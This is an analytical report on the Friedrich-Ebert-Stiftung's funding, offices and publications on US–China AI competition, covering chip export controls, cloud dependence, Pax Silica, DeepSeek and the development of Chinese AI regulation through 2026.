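# Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung on US–China technology rivalry and AI competition

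## The foundation, its offices and its publications on AI rivalry

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) is a German political foundation committed to social democracy. It runs civic education courses, awards scholarships, keeps an archive of the labour movement and has 97 offices abroad. Since 2023, several of its offices, its partner organisations and its journal have published papers and essays that bear on US–China competition over artificial intelligence. They cover the supply of advanced chips, Chinese regulation and Europe's options. The body of work is small and much of it is by people who do not work for FES, so it matters who wrote and edited each text.

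The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung is named after Friedrich Ebert, Germany's first democratically elected president, who died on 28 February 1925. According to the foundation's website for Asia, Ebert's will set aside the donations made at his funeral for a foundation, whose first concern was discrimination against workers in education. The Nazi government banned the foundation in 1933, it started again in 1946, and from 1963 it built up development work abroad with money from the federal development ministry, according to its annual report for 2025, *Für Soziale Demokratie* (2026).

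### Public money and party ties

FES is legally a registered association with members, and it depends on yearly grants. According to its annual report, it took in €200.3 million in 2024, of which federal ministries supplied €186.7 million, or about 93 percent. The development ministry gave €90 million, the interior ministry about €49 million, the Foreign Office about €26 million and the education ministry about €21 million. Donations came to €566,000. More than half of all spending, €110.7 million, went to international work. The foundation's worldwide staff fell from 1,532 in 2024 to 1,369 at the end of 2025.

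Until 2023 Germany funded its political foundations through the annual budget, without a statute defining which of them qualified. The far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), whose own foundation received nothing, challenged this in court and won on the central point. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *State funding of political foundations must be based on a separate act* (2023), explains the reasoning. A foundation and its party are separate organisations, but the party has formally recognised the foundation, they share basic convictions, and some of the same people may be active in both. The court concluded that public money for the foundation therefore helps the party compete, and that Parliament has to regulate it by law. The judges called a foundation's educational work "an important amplifier" of the party's political vision, although experts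 told them that a direct causal link between that work and a party's competitive position is virtually impossible to identify.

The Bundestag passed the missing law on 10 November 2023 with the support of every parliamentary group except the AfD (Frymark, *Germany*, Centre for Eastern Studies, Warsaw, 2023). The act, *Gesetz zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen aus dem Bundeshaushalt* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2023), names FES as the foundation close to the Social Democratic Party (SPD). A party may recognise only one foundation, which must be independent of the party in law and in fact and keep its distance from it. A foundation qualifies for funding only if its party has entered the Bundestag at group strength for at least the third term in a row, although a foundation that has been funded for two terms can keep its funding through one term in which its party drops out. It must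 also actively support the constitutional order and understanding between nations. Each foundation's share of the money follows its party's average result over the last four federal elections, so a poor SPD result affects the FES budget gradually and only in part. Foundations must publish an annual report and name anyone who gives more than €10,000 in a year.

FES is allowed to teach, do research, advise politicians, fund students and work with parties and unions abroad. It may not act as campaign staff for the SPD, and it forbids the use of its publications in election campaigns. An FES paper on China is therefore not a statement of SPD policy, but it will probably start from social democratic assumptions about labour, public investment and international institutions.

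### The offices

Five offices are relevant here. The two in China, in Beijing and Shanghai, grew out of a standing dialogue between the SPD and the Communist Party of China, which Willy Brandt, then chairman of the SPD, and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping agreed on when they met in 1984. That dialogue "forms the core" of the work, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Our work in China*, and its stated aim is to build mutual trust through exchange across ideological boundaries. The offices also work with universities, think tanks and unions in the official Chinese federation on social policy, sustainable growth, labour and international affairs. Technology rivalry has entered this programme through research policy. In October 2024 the two offices held a joint meeting on scientific cooperation in times of geopolitical competition, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Events*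 page. Working with these partners gives FES access that an outside critic would lack, but it probably also makes the China offices unlikely to criticise Beijing bluntly.

The Washington office covers the United States and Canada. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Mission in USA and Canada* describes three tasks: keeping up contacts in government, research and the media, holding conferences on transatlantic themes, and analysing North American politics for other FES offices, lawmakers and the public.

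The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's New York office deals with the United Nations, the international financial institutions in Washington and partners in developing countries. It wants to "strengthen the voices of the Global South, labor and other progressive actors", according to the foundation's *Globalization with a Democratic and Social Design*. Its permanent areas of work are the world economy, peace and security, and the reform of multilateral institutions. The office belongs to the Global and European Policy department in Berlin, according to the foundation's *About us*.

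The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) opened its Brussels office in October 1973. The foundation's *EU Office* lists six topics, including foreign and security policy, trade and development, and trade union dialogue, but not technology policy. In 2021 FES added two specialised centres in Brussels, one on climate and one on the future of work. The office's partners include the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), the Brussels think tank of the European centre-left.

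None of these offices works mainly on AI. Each takes up the subject through its existing work, which helps explain why a paper from Shanghai covers shared prosperity and a brief from New York covers the United Nations.

### Three kinds of publication

Some FES papers come out of workshops or expert discussions. The one on AI and China is *The age of artificial intelligence*, a 22-page policy paper from the Shanghai office by Becker, Chen Dingding and colleagues (2023). One of its four authors, René Bormann, now heads the finance desk in the foundation's policy advice unit, so staff and outside experts wrote it together. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Halbleiterstrategie für Deutschland und Europa* is a four-page semiconductor strategy from a workshop for young social democrats in which FES scholarship holders took part. The foundation publishes these papers, but they present the participants'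 conclusions and are not resolutions of its board.

Policy briefs have a single outside author and often several publishers. The main one on this subject is Francesca Bria's *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (2026), which deals with digital infrastructure as a source of power and with a European response. FEPS and the FES office in New York published it with centre-left foundations in Vienna, Paris, Madrid and Stockholm. Christian Salm of FEPS, Volker Lehmann of FES New York and Sebastian Schublach of the Karl-Renner-Institut, the Austrian partner, edited the content. The European Parliament helped to pay for the brief, and the disclaimer in the imprint covers only the Parliament: "It does not represent the view of the European Parliament." FES and FEPS hold the copyright, but Bria writes in her own voice, using phrases such as "what I have been calling the political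 economy of the digital stack".

Bria also has a stake in the argument. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's announcement of the brief, *Publication by FEPS and FES*, introduces Bria as an innovation economist who leads the EuroStack Initiative at Stiftung Mercator in Berlin. The brief recommends EuroStack, a proposal for European capacity at every layer of digital technology. It is therefore the work of an advocate, though that is no reason to dismiss the case for EuroStack.

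The third kind is the magazine essay. FES publishes the *IPG-Journal* in German and *International Politics and Society* (IPS) in English. The foundation's organisation chart places the *IPG-Journal* in its international department, under Nikolaos Gavalakis, and the database European Sources Online lists FES as the publisher of IPS articles. The essays are signed and give their authors' opinions, and the editors choose what to print. Quan Zhao's essay on Chinese AI regulation is one example. The foundation's blog on the future of work is similar. *Europe's Path to Semiconductor Autonomy* (2025) is an issue of that blog, and one of its pieces, *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, is by Hillrichs, an economist at the German research institute ifo.

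The main dated texts on AI and chips are these:

- March 2023: Becker and colleagues, *The age of artificial intelligence: prosperity for all?*, policy paper, FES Shanghai.
- 2025: *Europe's Path to Semiconductor Autonomy*, issue 2025/9 of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung blog on the future of work, with the essay by Hillrichs.
- Autumn 2025 at the earliest: *Halbleiterstrategie für Deutschland und Europa*, workshop paper, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung.
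- February 2026: Bria, *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, policy brief, FEPS and FES New York with partners.

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's library catalogue, *Publications of the Foundation*, lists 116 titles from the Shanghai office. Of the first twenty listed, dated 2019 to December 2024, one is about AI and none has chips or technical standards in its title. The rest cover subjects such as automation at car suppliers, labour conflicts in food delivery, garment-making for online platforms, pensions and carbon neutrality. The Shanghai office has thus written a good deal about how technology affects Chinese workers but very little about rivalry between states over technology. The foundation's *Progressive politics* page shows recent Washington titles on blue-collar voters, climate technology and, in *What now?* (July 2026), the future of transatlantic relations.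 None of them is about AI or chips.

FES speaks in its own name in the annual report, but only in general terms. It writes that power politics by the United States, China and Russia, together with geoeconomic competition, weakens multilateral solutions. In the context of arms control, it calls for standards, transparency and means of verification for new technologies from the outset. The passage mentions neither AI nor export controls. Individual authors do take positions on chip exports to China, which should be attributed to them rather than to FES.

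### The terms of the debate

*Compute* is the processing power that AI models need. Developers use it to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal values, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. They need more of it every time someone uses the finished model. Both jobs run mainly on advanced chips in large data centres, so a country short of such chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer users. Hillrichs stresses that types of semiconductor differ greatly and are made through complex global value chains. A country can be good at making chips for cars or industrial machines and still have to import the ones that train AI.

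*Export controls* are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. In the AI contest, they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Licensing is more flexible than a ban because officials can grant, delay or refuse each request and change their policy without rewriting the list.

The *digital stack* is the set of layers that digital services rest on. Raw materials and chips are at the bottom, networks and cloud services are in the middle, and data and AI models are at the top. (Cloud services are computing power and storage that customers rent in someone else's data centre.) Each layer depends on the ones below it. A hospital in Lyon that uses a French AI model on an American cloud still depends on the American company, and through it on whoever makes the chips.

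*Digital sovereignty* is the ability of a state or region to decide about the digital technologies it depends on. Some authors think this requires making the critical parts at home, while others think it is enough to have several suppliers and the freedom to switch between them. Bria wants more European capacity but considers self-sufficiency neither feasible nor desirable, and argues that cooperation can increase the sovereignty of all partners at once.

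### The three powers in late 2026

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest AI models. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and these are some months behind. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), finds that open models have consistently closed the gap to the frontier within months, though it expects the leading firms to fight harder to protect their lead. The two countries also have somewhat different aims. Turowski, who heads the Beijing office of the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, the foundation close to the party Die Linke, sees American firms pursuing the most powerful models while China concentrates on using AI across its whole economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes Chinese developers pursuing other lines of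 progress, which it attributes to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. Europe is far behind both countries in products that people use. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation published Weber (2026), *The Geopolitics of AI App Exports*, a study of generative AI apps on Android devices up to the end of April 2026. The foundation gives the totals as 1.35 billion downloads for American apps, 205 million for Chinese ones and 1.26 million for the app of the French company Mistral. Almost 87 percent of Mistral's downloads came from EU countries. Downloads measure reach among consumers and reveal little about a model's quality or its use in industry, but that limitation can't account for a gap of roughly a thousand to one between the American apps and Mistral's.

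## Chips, cloud computing and export controls as instruments of power

Europeans who use American apps on American clouds also depend, indirectly, on decisions made in Washington. Bria describes how a government can "weaponise" this kind of dependence by using it to put pressure on other states. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponised interdependence" in 2019. They distinguished two ways to exploit a central position in a network: cutting others off and watching what passes through. Bria adds a third way, shaping a service to suit the interests of the country that controls it.

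The argument has four steps. First, production of something essential concentrates in a few places. Second, other countries come to rely on that supply and can't replace it quickly. Third, whoever controls the supply can refuse access or attach conditions. Fourth, the dependent state changes its policy, either after a cut-off or for fear of one. Bria's brief has good evidence for the first three steps but much less for the fourth.

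### Advanced chips

Bria writes that chips are made in a handful of facilities, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading processors, South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States is not on Bria's list, but it has used chips as leverage more than any other country. It can do so because the main designers of AI chips, above all Nvidia, are American, and because its rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. But *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan still hold key chokepoints, so American export controls succeed only if these allies can impose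 similar ones.

A licence with conditions illustrates the third step better than an outright ban. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, changed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse such sales, and now they decide case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, a measure that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The H200 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's more advanced B200 scores about 36,000 and stays out of reach. There is a similar ceiling on memory bandwidth. The exporter must also show that:

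- the sale will delay no American customer's order and take no factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen the customers who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips before export.

Applicants must also list remote users from China and seven other places. The policy therefore keeps Chinese buyers supplied but behind, and it gives the American government information about who rents the chips. Bria's phrase for American policy after 2025, "managed scarcity", describes it well.

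The fourth step has not gone as the mechanism would predict. A dependent state can retaliate or look for substitutes instead of giving in, and China has done both. It put more money into its own chips, and in 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying the weaker models that Nvidia could still sell there. It also has leverage of its own. Chaisse (2025), in *Intertwined economies, diverging systems*, an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, points to Beijing's restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony.

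### Cloud services and the prosecutor's email account

A few very large providers, most of them American, control the vast majority of the world's cloud infrastructure. A government that runs its ministries, hospitals and schools on one of these clouds can't leave quickly, because its data, software and staff skills are tied to that provider. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer faster than a chip exporter can, because it can close an account within minutes, while chips already in a data centre keep working after an embargo.

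Bria takes the case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague as proof that a foreign company can cut off critical services at Washington's behest. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's actions against the United States and Israel, including its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions named the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and Bria writes that Microsoft then blocked his email account.

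Microsoft's account is narrower. The company said in June 2025 that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and that it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court. In both versions, Khan lost access because of American sanctions, but Microsoft's statement does not make clear who disconnected the account. The case is serious because it shows that American sanctions can cut off one person's email access in The Hague. Washington did not switch off the whole institution, although the court would face the same legal problem on a larger scale if sanctions ever covered all of it.

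The pressure didn't work in the sense of Bria's fourth step, since the court kept its warrants in force through 2025. Instead, it led customers to look for alternatives. In autumn 2025, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Bria also connects the case with Denmark, where the digital minister, Caroline Stage, announced a move away from Microsoft. The brief's phrase "government use" is too broad, because that move began with Stage's own ministry.

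The other concern is US government access to data. Bria writes that the US Cloud Act obliges American companies to hand over data regardless of where they store it. The 2018 act requires a valid legal order, such as a warrant, and providers can contest some orders, so it does not give the government general access to European servers. But Bria is right that storing data in Frankfurt does not by itself protect it if the company is American.

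### American rules up to late 2026

Bria's history of US policy begins with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The framework revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the trained parameters of certain advanced closed models. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none, and most others faced quotas. In *AI*, Hmaidi and Chang (2025), who research China at the Berlin institute MERICS, described a comprehensive worldwide system of export quotas and reported great scepticism in other countries and in the industry.

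According to Bria, the Commerce Department rescinded the framework in May 2025 and moved from regulation to "cartel logic", meaning waivers, bilateral deals and supply-chain blocs. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains, however, that in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only announced that it intended to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. An older licence requirement stayed in force throughout. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, even if the chips went to a subsidiary elsewhere. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, according to Gayed (2026) in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

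The bureau also brought in new restrictions that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as closing a gap that had let Chinese companies rent, in third countries, chips they could not import. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the main changes in its client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the US commerce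 secretary, Howard Lutnick, judged that these five countries carried a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the licence.

This supports much of Bria's argument. Washington now uses its control over chips to decide who may rent computing power in other countries, which links the two layers of the digital stack more closely than when the brief appeared. The licence requirement for the five countries also does not apply to qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, which will probably make the region more dependent on American clouds. However, the 132-page regulation shows that the administration is still writing rules while it makes deals.

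### Stargate and Pax Silica

Bria treats Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, as part of the same strategy because it keeps the most advanced AI in the United States. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* makes clear that the money is private. When OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented the project at the White House in January 2025, the $500 billion was a four-year target, not money they already had. By September 2025 the partners put their planned investment at more than $400 billion. They had also announced a large site in Abu Dhabi, so Stargate is not purely domestic. Still, a data centre there that runs on Nvidia chips needs American licences, so Washington can let computing power spread abroad while keeping some control over it.

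Pax Silica is an American initiative, signed in Washington in December 2025, to organise the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure among partner countries. Bria names nine partners, including the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, but *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) from ITIF, another Washington think tank, lists seven original signatories, namely the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The European Union was a guest, which Bria calls a deliberate "divide-and-rule strategy" that favours bilateral deals over dealing with the EU as a bloc. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* similarly argues that the US National Security Strategy presents a fragmented Europe as easier to manage, and that Europe weakens its own bargaining position by lacking a cohesive industrial policy for chips.

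The EU's guest status ended in June 2026, when the Commission signed the declaration on its behalf (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Greece announced their own participation in the same week. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France was among the most vocal sceptics and saw Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission described the declaration as a political statement without legal force. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Washington has accepted the EU as a bloc but also signs up member states individually, so Bria's suspicion is less well founded than it was in February, though not entirely wrong.

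Membership of Pax Silica does not exempt a country from export controls. In November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a further text on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, signed the same week that Washington added it to the list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips.

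### Who controls whom in Washington

The brief treats American technology companies mainly as a means for the state to exert power abroad. *The Authoritarian Stack* (FES, 2025), an earlier study led by Bria and funded by the foundation's Future of Work programme, examines the influence that companies and investors have over the state. It describes a dataset of 245 actors, thousands of connections between them and $45 billion in documented financial flows. The study argues that companies such as Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX, backed by a network around Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Alex Karp and Elon Musk, are turning core functions of government into private platforms. An entry by jboy in an online link directory, also titled *The Authoritarian Stack*, quotes the project's description of a cycle in which ideology justifies investment, investment captures state power, state power secures contracts,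 and contracts pay for infrastructure that the government can no longer do without. The returns then finance more ideology.

*The Authoritarian Stack*, Bria's article for the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, opens with a $10 billion deal between the US Army and Palantir in the summer of 2025. That figure is the maximum under a framework agreement of up to ten years, not a sum the Army has committed to spend. A map of investments and contracts can show who has financial ties to whom, but it can't establish that those ties decided a particular policy, as a claim of "capture" requires. The article still raises a difficulty for the later brief. If companies have this much influence in Washington, some chip policy may serve their sales rather than a plan to dominate other states, and the permission to sell H200s to China could be read either way.

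Web searches turned up no publication by the FES Washington office on AI, export controls or China, though one may exist.

### China's Digital Silk Road

Beijing has promoted the Digital Silk Road since the mid-2010s as the digital part of its Belt and Road programme of infrastructure abroad. Bria devotes much less space to it than to American policy. According to the brief, the Digital Silk Road extends complete digital supply chains across Asia, Africa, Latin America and parts of Europe and creates dependence on Beijing. Bria notes that Chinese companies have made significant inroads in telecommunications networks, online commerce and smart-city systems. Bria also warns that surveillance technology from both the United States and China, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, can bring ideas about privacy and the state that don't fit the importing country.

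That account covers the first two steps of the mechanism. It includes no case in which Beijing threatened to switch off a network to change another government's policy, and nothing comparable to the prosecutor's email account. Beijing could make such a threat, because networks need software updates, spare parts and maintenance for years after the sale. AI fits the pattern less well. China's most successful AI exports in 2026 include open-weight models, and a foreign ministry or company that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. American chip controls probably also limit how much AI computing power Chinese cloud companies can offer abroad, since they are short of it at home.

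### What DeepSeek's R1 showed about scarce compute

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Bria argues that the model challenged the assumption that scarce compute guarantees American dominance, because better algorithms had partly made up for restricted hardware. As evidence, the brief notes that R1 reportedly cost under $6 million in compute and that Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value in a single session.

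The first number is for V3, the base model from which DeepSeek developed R1, and comes from the company's technical report on V3. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.79 million hours of chip time used to train V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gave about $5.6 million. This covers one successful training run. It excludes earlier research and failed experiments, as the report states, and also salaries and the cost of buying the chips. It also excludes the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at only $294,000. The efficiency was real, but the figure isn't comparable to an American laboratory's total spending.

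The chips DeepSeek used matter as much as the price. It trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to stay within the first American export limits. Washington banned its sale to China in October 2023. R1 therefore shows how far a very capable team could get with somewhat restricted American chips, but it is little evidence of what that team could do without any American chips.

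A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so Nvidia's $593 billion loss in market value on 27 January 2025 shows that many investors suddenly expected lower demand for its chips. They soon changed their minds, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before the fall. Cheaper AI models can even increase demand for chips by attracting more users.

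Bria also presents the end of the AI Diffusion Framework as Washington's response to DeepSeek. Apart from the order of events, little supports this reading. Turkel's Hudson Institute commentary, *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, describes DeepSeek's R1 as a wake-up call that led to demands for stricter controls. The Commerce Department justified dropping the framework by citing the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries.

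### Slower progress or faster substitution

The best evidence that export controls slow China down comes from Chinese companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that the most severe problem was the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources. Wang expected tighter American controls to "widen the gap" between the two countries in the short term. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which undercuts the use of DeepSeek as proof that controls don't matter. CSIS goes further and thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that without the controls China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips, but this guess is weaker evidence than the executives' statements.

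The argument that export controls lead China to replace American chips with its own rests on Nvidia's lost sales. Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to about half in four years, and in October of that year that it had fallen to zero. Huang wanted to sell chips to China, so he had a strong reason to call the controls a failure. Beijing's pressure on Chinese buyers also contributed as much to the last part of the fall as American rules did. Even so, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers gave them the money and experience to improve. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a reposted expert comment, argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing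 advanced AI.

Smuggling makes both effects harder to measure. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have ended up in China. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in spring 2026, would require companies to verify that their chips remain in authorised locations.

The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different periods. A chip shortage holds a company back this year, while a domestic industry takes many years to catch up, and Chinese factories still lack the most advanced Dutch machines. Most likely, the controls have given the United States more time but will lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry later. Licensing H200s gives up some of that time, and it may not win back the market, because Chinese buyers now know that Washington can change the terms again.

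## Chinese AI regulation and the prospects for agreement with China

In 2022, the Shanghai office of FES asked Chinese and German experts what rules AI needed and whether countries could agree on them. This led to the 2023 policy paper *The age of artificial intelligence*.

### The workshops behind the Shanghai paper

Becker and colleagues wrote the paper after four workshops that FES Shanghai held with the Intellisia Institute, a think tank in Guangzhou, between September 2022 and February 2023. Holger Becker was then an SPD member of the Bundestag. His co-authors were Chen Dingding, who heads Intellisia, Qiu Zeqi, a sociologist at Peking University, and René Bormann, who directed the Shanghai office at the time. Five others contributed, including the chief scientist of the insurer Ping An and a labour lawyer from the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the German trade unions.

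The foreword describes the paper's positions as "the essence of our discussions". Workshops like these can show what well-connected Chinese and German experts were willing to sign jointly, but not how many people in either country share those views. They are also weak evidence of how Chinese rules work in practice, since the paper presents no data on enforcement. The paper doesn't record who disagreed with whom. Joint texts tend to leave out whatever one side can't sign, which may be why the paper never mentions censorship.

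The paper has a cover date of March 2023 but was finished later, since it cites a report on generative AI that the Norwegian consumer council published in June 2023 and several web pages last accessed on 12 July. It nevertheless omits the draft rules on generative AI that Chinese regulators published in April. The paper is best read as a description of Chinese policy at about the end of 2022.

### A "rather laissez-faire" China

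China had no general AI law at that point. Becker and colleagues describe three sets of rules that partly filled the gap:

- The science ministry's ethical norms of September 2021 list six aims, among them promoting human welfare, protecting privacy and keeping AI controllable, but do not define them.
- Rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what each user sees in a news feed or an online shop, took effect in March 2022. They limit the use of algorithms to sway public opinion and require companies to file certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
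- Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes, followed in January 2023. Providers must label synthetic voices, faces and similar content.

The paper contrasts this with the EU's approach. In the paper's view, China promotes innovation and, more recently, "common prosperity" (a wider sharing of wealth) through "a rather laissez-faire model". The EU puts more weight on preventing harm and protecting individual rights, and its AI Act, then still a draft, covered the whole field by sorting systems according to risk. The paper suggests that the EU could learn from how China nurtures champion technology companies, and China from the EU's systematic approach to regulation.

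"Laissez-faire" poorly describes the years in which China wrote these rules. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that China regulated lightly from 2017 to early 2020 and then cracked down until late 2022. In that second period, the authorities stopped Ant Group's share listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba, one of the champions Europe was supposed to learn from, $2.8 billion. The label fits better if it refers only to safety and individual rights, because Chinese regulators were then mainly concerned with controlling information.

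### Delivery riders, data workers and unions

The paper is more specific about work. Becker and colleagues describe food delivery riders whose platform's algorithm penalises late orders without allowing for unforeseen delays. Some riders break traffic rules to avoid losing points, which causes frequent accidents. Becker and colleagues also worry about "ghost workers", who clean and classify data for AI systems without the status and protection of ordinary employees. Later, however, they recommend data cleaning as a source of new jobs without addressing these conditions.

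The paper advises unions and employers to protect workers' data, review AI systems used in hiring and appraisal, and insist that people can explain and trace important decisions. It also recommends that unions help decide how a company introduces AI, with advice from independent experts because the technology often exceeds a union's expertise. This is close to German codetermination, under which works councils have legal rights over technology that monitors staff. In China, every legal union belongs to a federation under the Communist Party's leadership, and the paper does not explain how joint decisions would work there.

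The paper also overlooks a relevant Chinese rule when it contrasts China with a rights-based EU. Article 20 of the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that set orders, pay, hours and penalties. It sets no maximum number of orders and no minimum delivery time, so it may not have helped riders much. But it shows that Beijing had already made the treatment of platform workers part of AI regulation.

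### Whether China had practical guidance

Becker and colleagues conclude that China had set out principles "but not put any practical guidance in place". Industries and departments therefore interpreted the principles for themselves, which made reviews complex and confusing.

This is fair for the ethical norms but not for the two CAC regulations. According to Singer and Sheehan, these led platforms to add a setting that lets users turn off algorithmic recommendations. They also created a mandatory registry of algorithms, and running it taught officials which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible. The Shanghai paper does mention algorithm filing, and its endnotes list an earlier Carnegie study of the registry. In early 2023, China had a few working procedures, but Singer and Sheehan agree that many provisions, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive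 energy", were too vague to enforce.

The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 would have required developers of generative AI to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars published objections, and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final Interim Measures of July 2023 adopted many of their suggestions.

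TC260, a standards committee linked to the CAC, then wrote detailed technical requirements. Under the February 2024 version, for example, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer. Singer and Sheehan consider the requirements highly burdensome but clearer than what came before. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

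Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* summarises research by Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, who find that companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help to shape safeguards through self-regulation and commercial strategy. The changes to the 2023 draft support this finding, though companies had much more influence over how to comply than over what the state wanted from them. The CAC's specialist teams still audit how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

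### Chinese rules up to late 2026

Singer and Sheehan attribute shifts in Chinese policy to the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. Beijing tightens control when both are strong and gives companies more room when both are weak. ChatGPT and an economic slump led to looser control from late 2022, and during this period the government also put off a comprehensive AI law. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored confidence while the economy remained weak, so the pattern no longer clearly predicts policy.

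Since then China has mostly tightened its rules, one subject at a time. Since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and metadata in the file, which extends the labelling duty that the Shanghai paper described for deepfakes. An amendment to the national Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI. By early 2026 the CAC had also proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, out of concern about addiction and dependence. These rules cover harm to users as well as political content, so the paper's contrast between China and the EU has become weaker.

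The government returned to broader legislation in November 2026, when the country's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* on the Chinese news site ifeng. The announcement describes plans and doesn't yet give companies rules to follow. Singer and Sheehan describe how this agency gained influence over AI policy at the CAC's expense when growth became the priority, so a law it shapes would probably pay more attention to the costs for industry than the CAC's first draft on generative AI did.

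### Technical standards

Countries that can't agree on laws may still agree on how to test and describe AI systems. Becker and colleagues call for interoperability between national standards, with common terms and methods for classifying AI systems, describing their life cycle, recording incidents and checking whether systems meet requirements. They warn that national rules will otherwise become fragmented and incompatible. A company would then have to test the same product several times against different definitions of risk.

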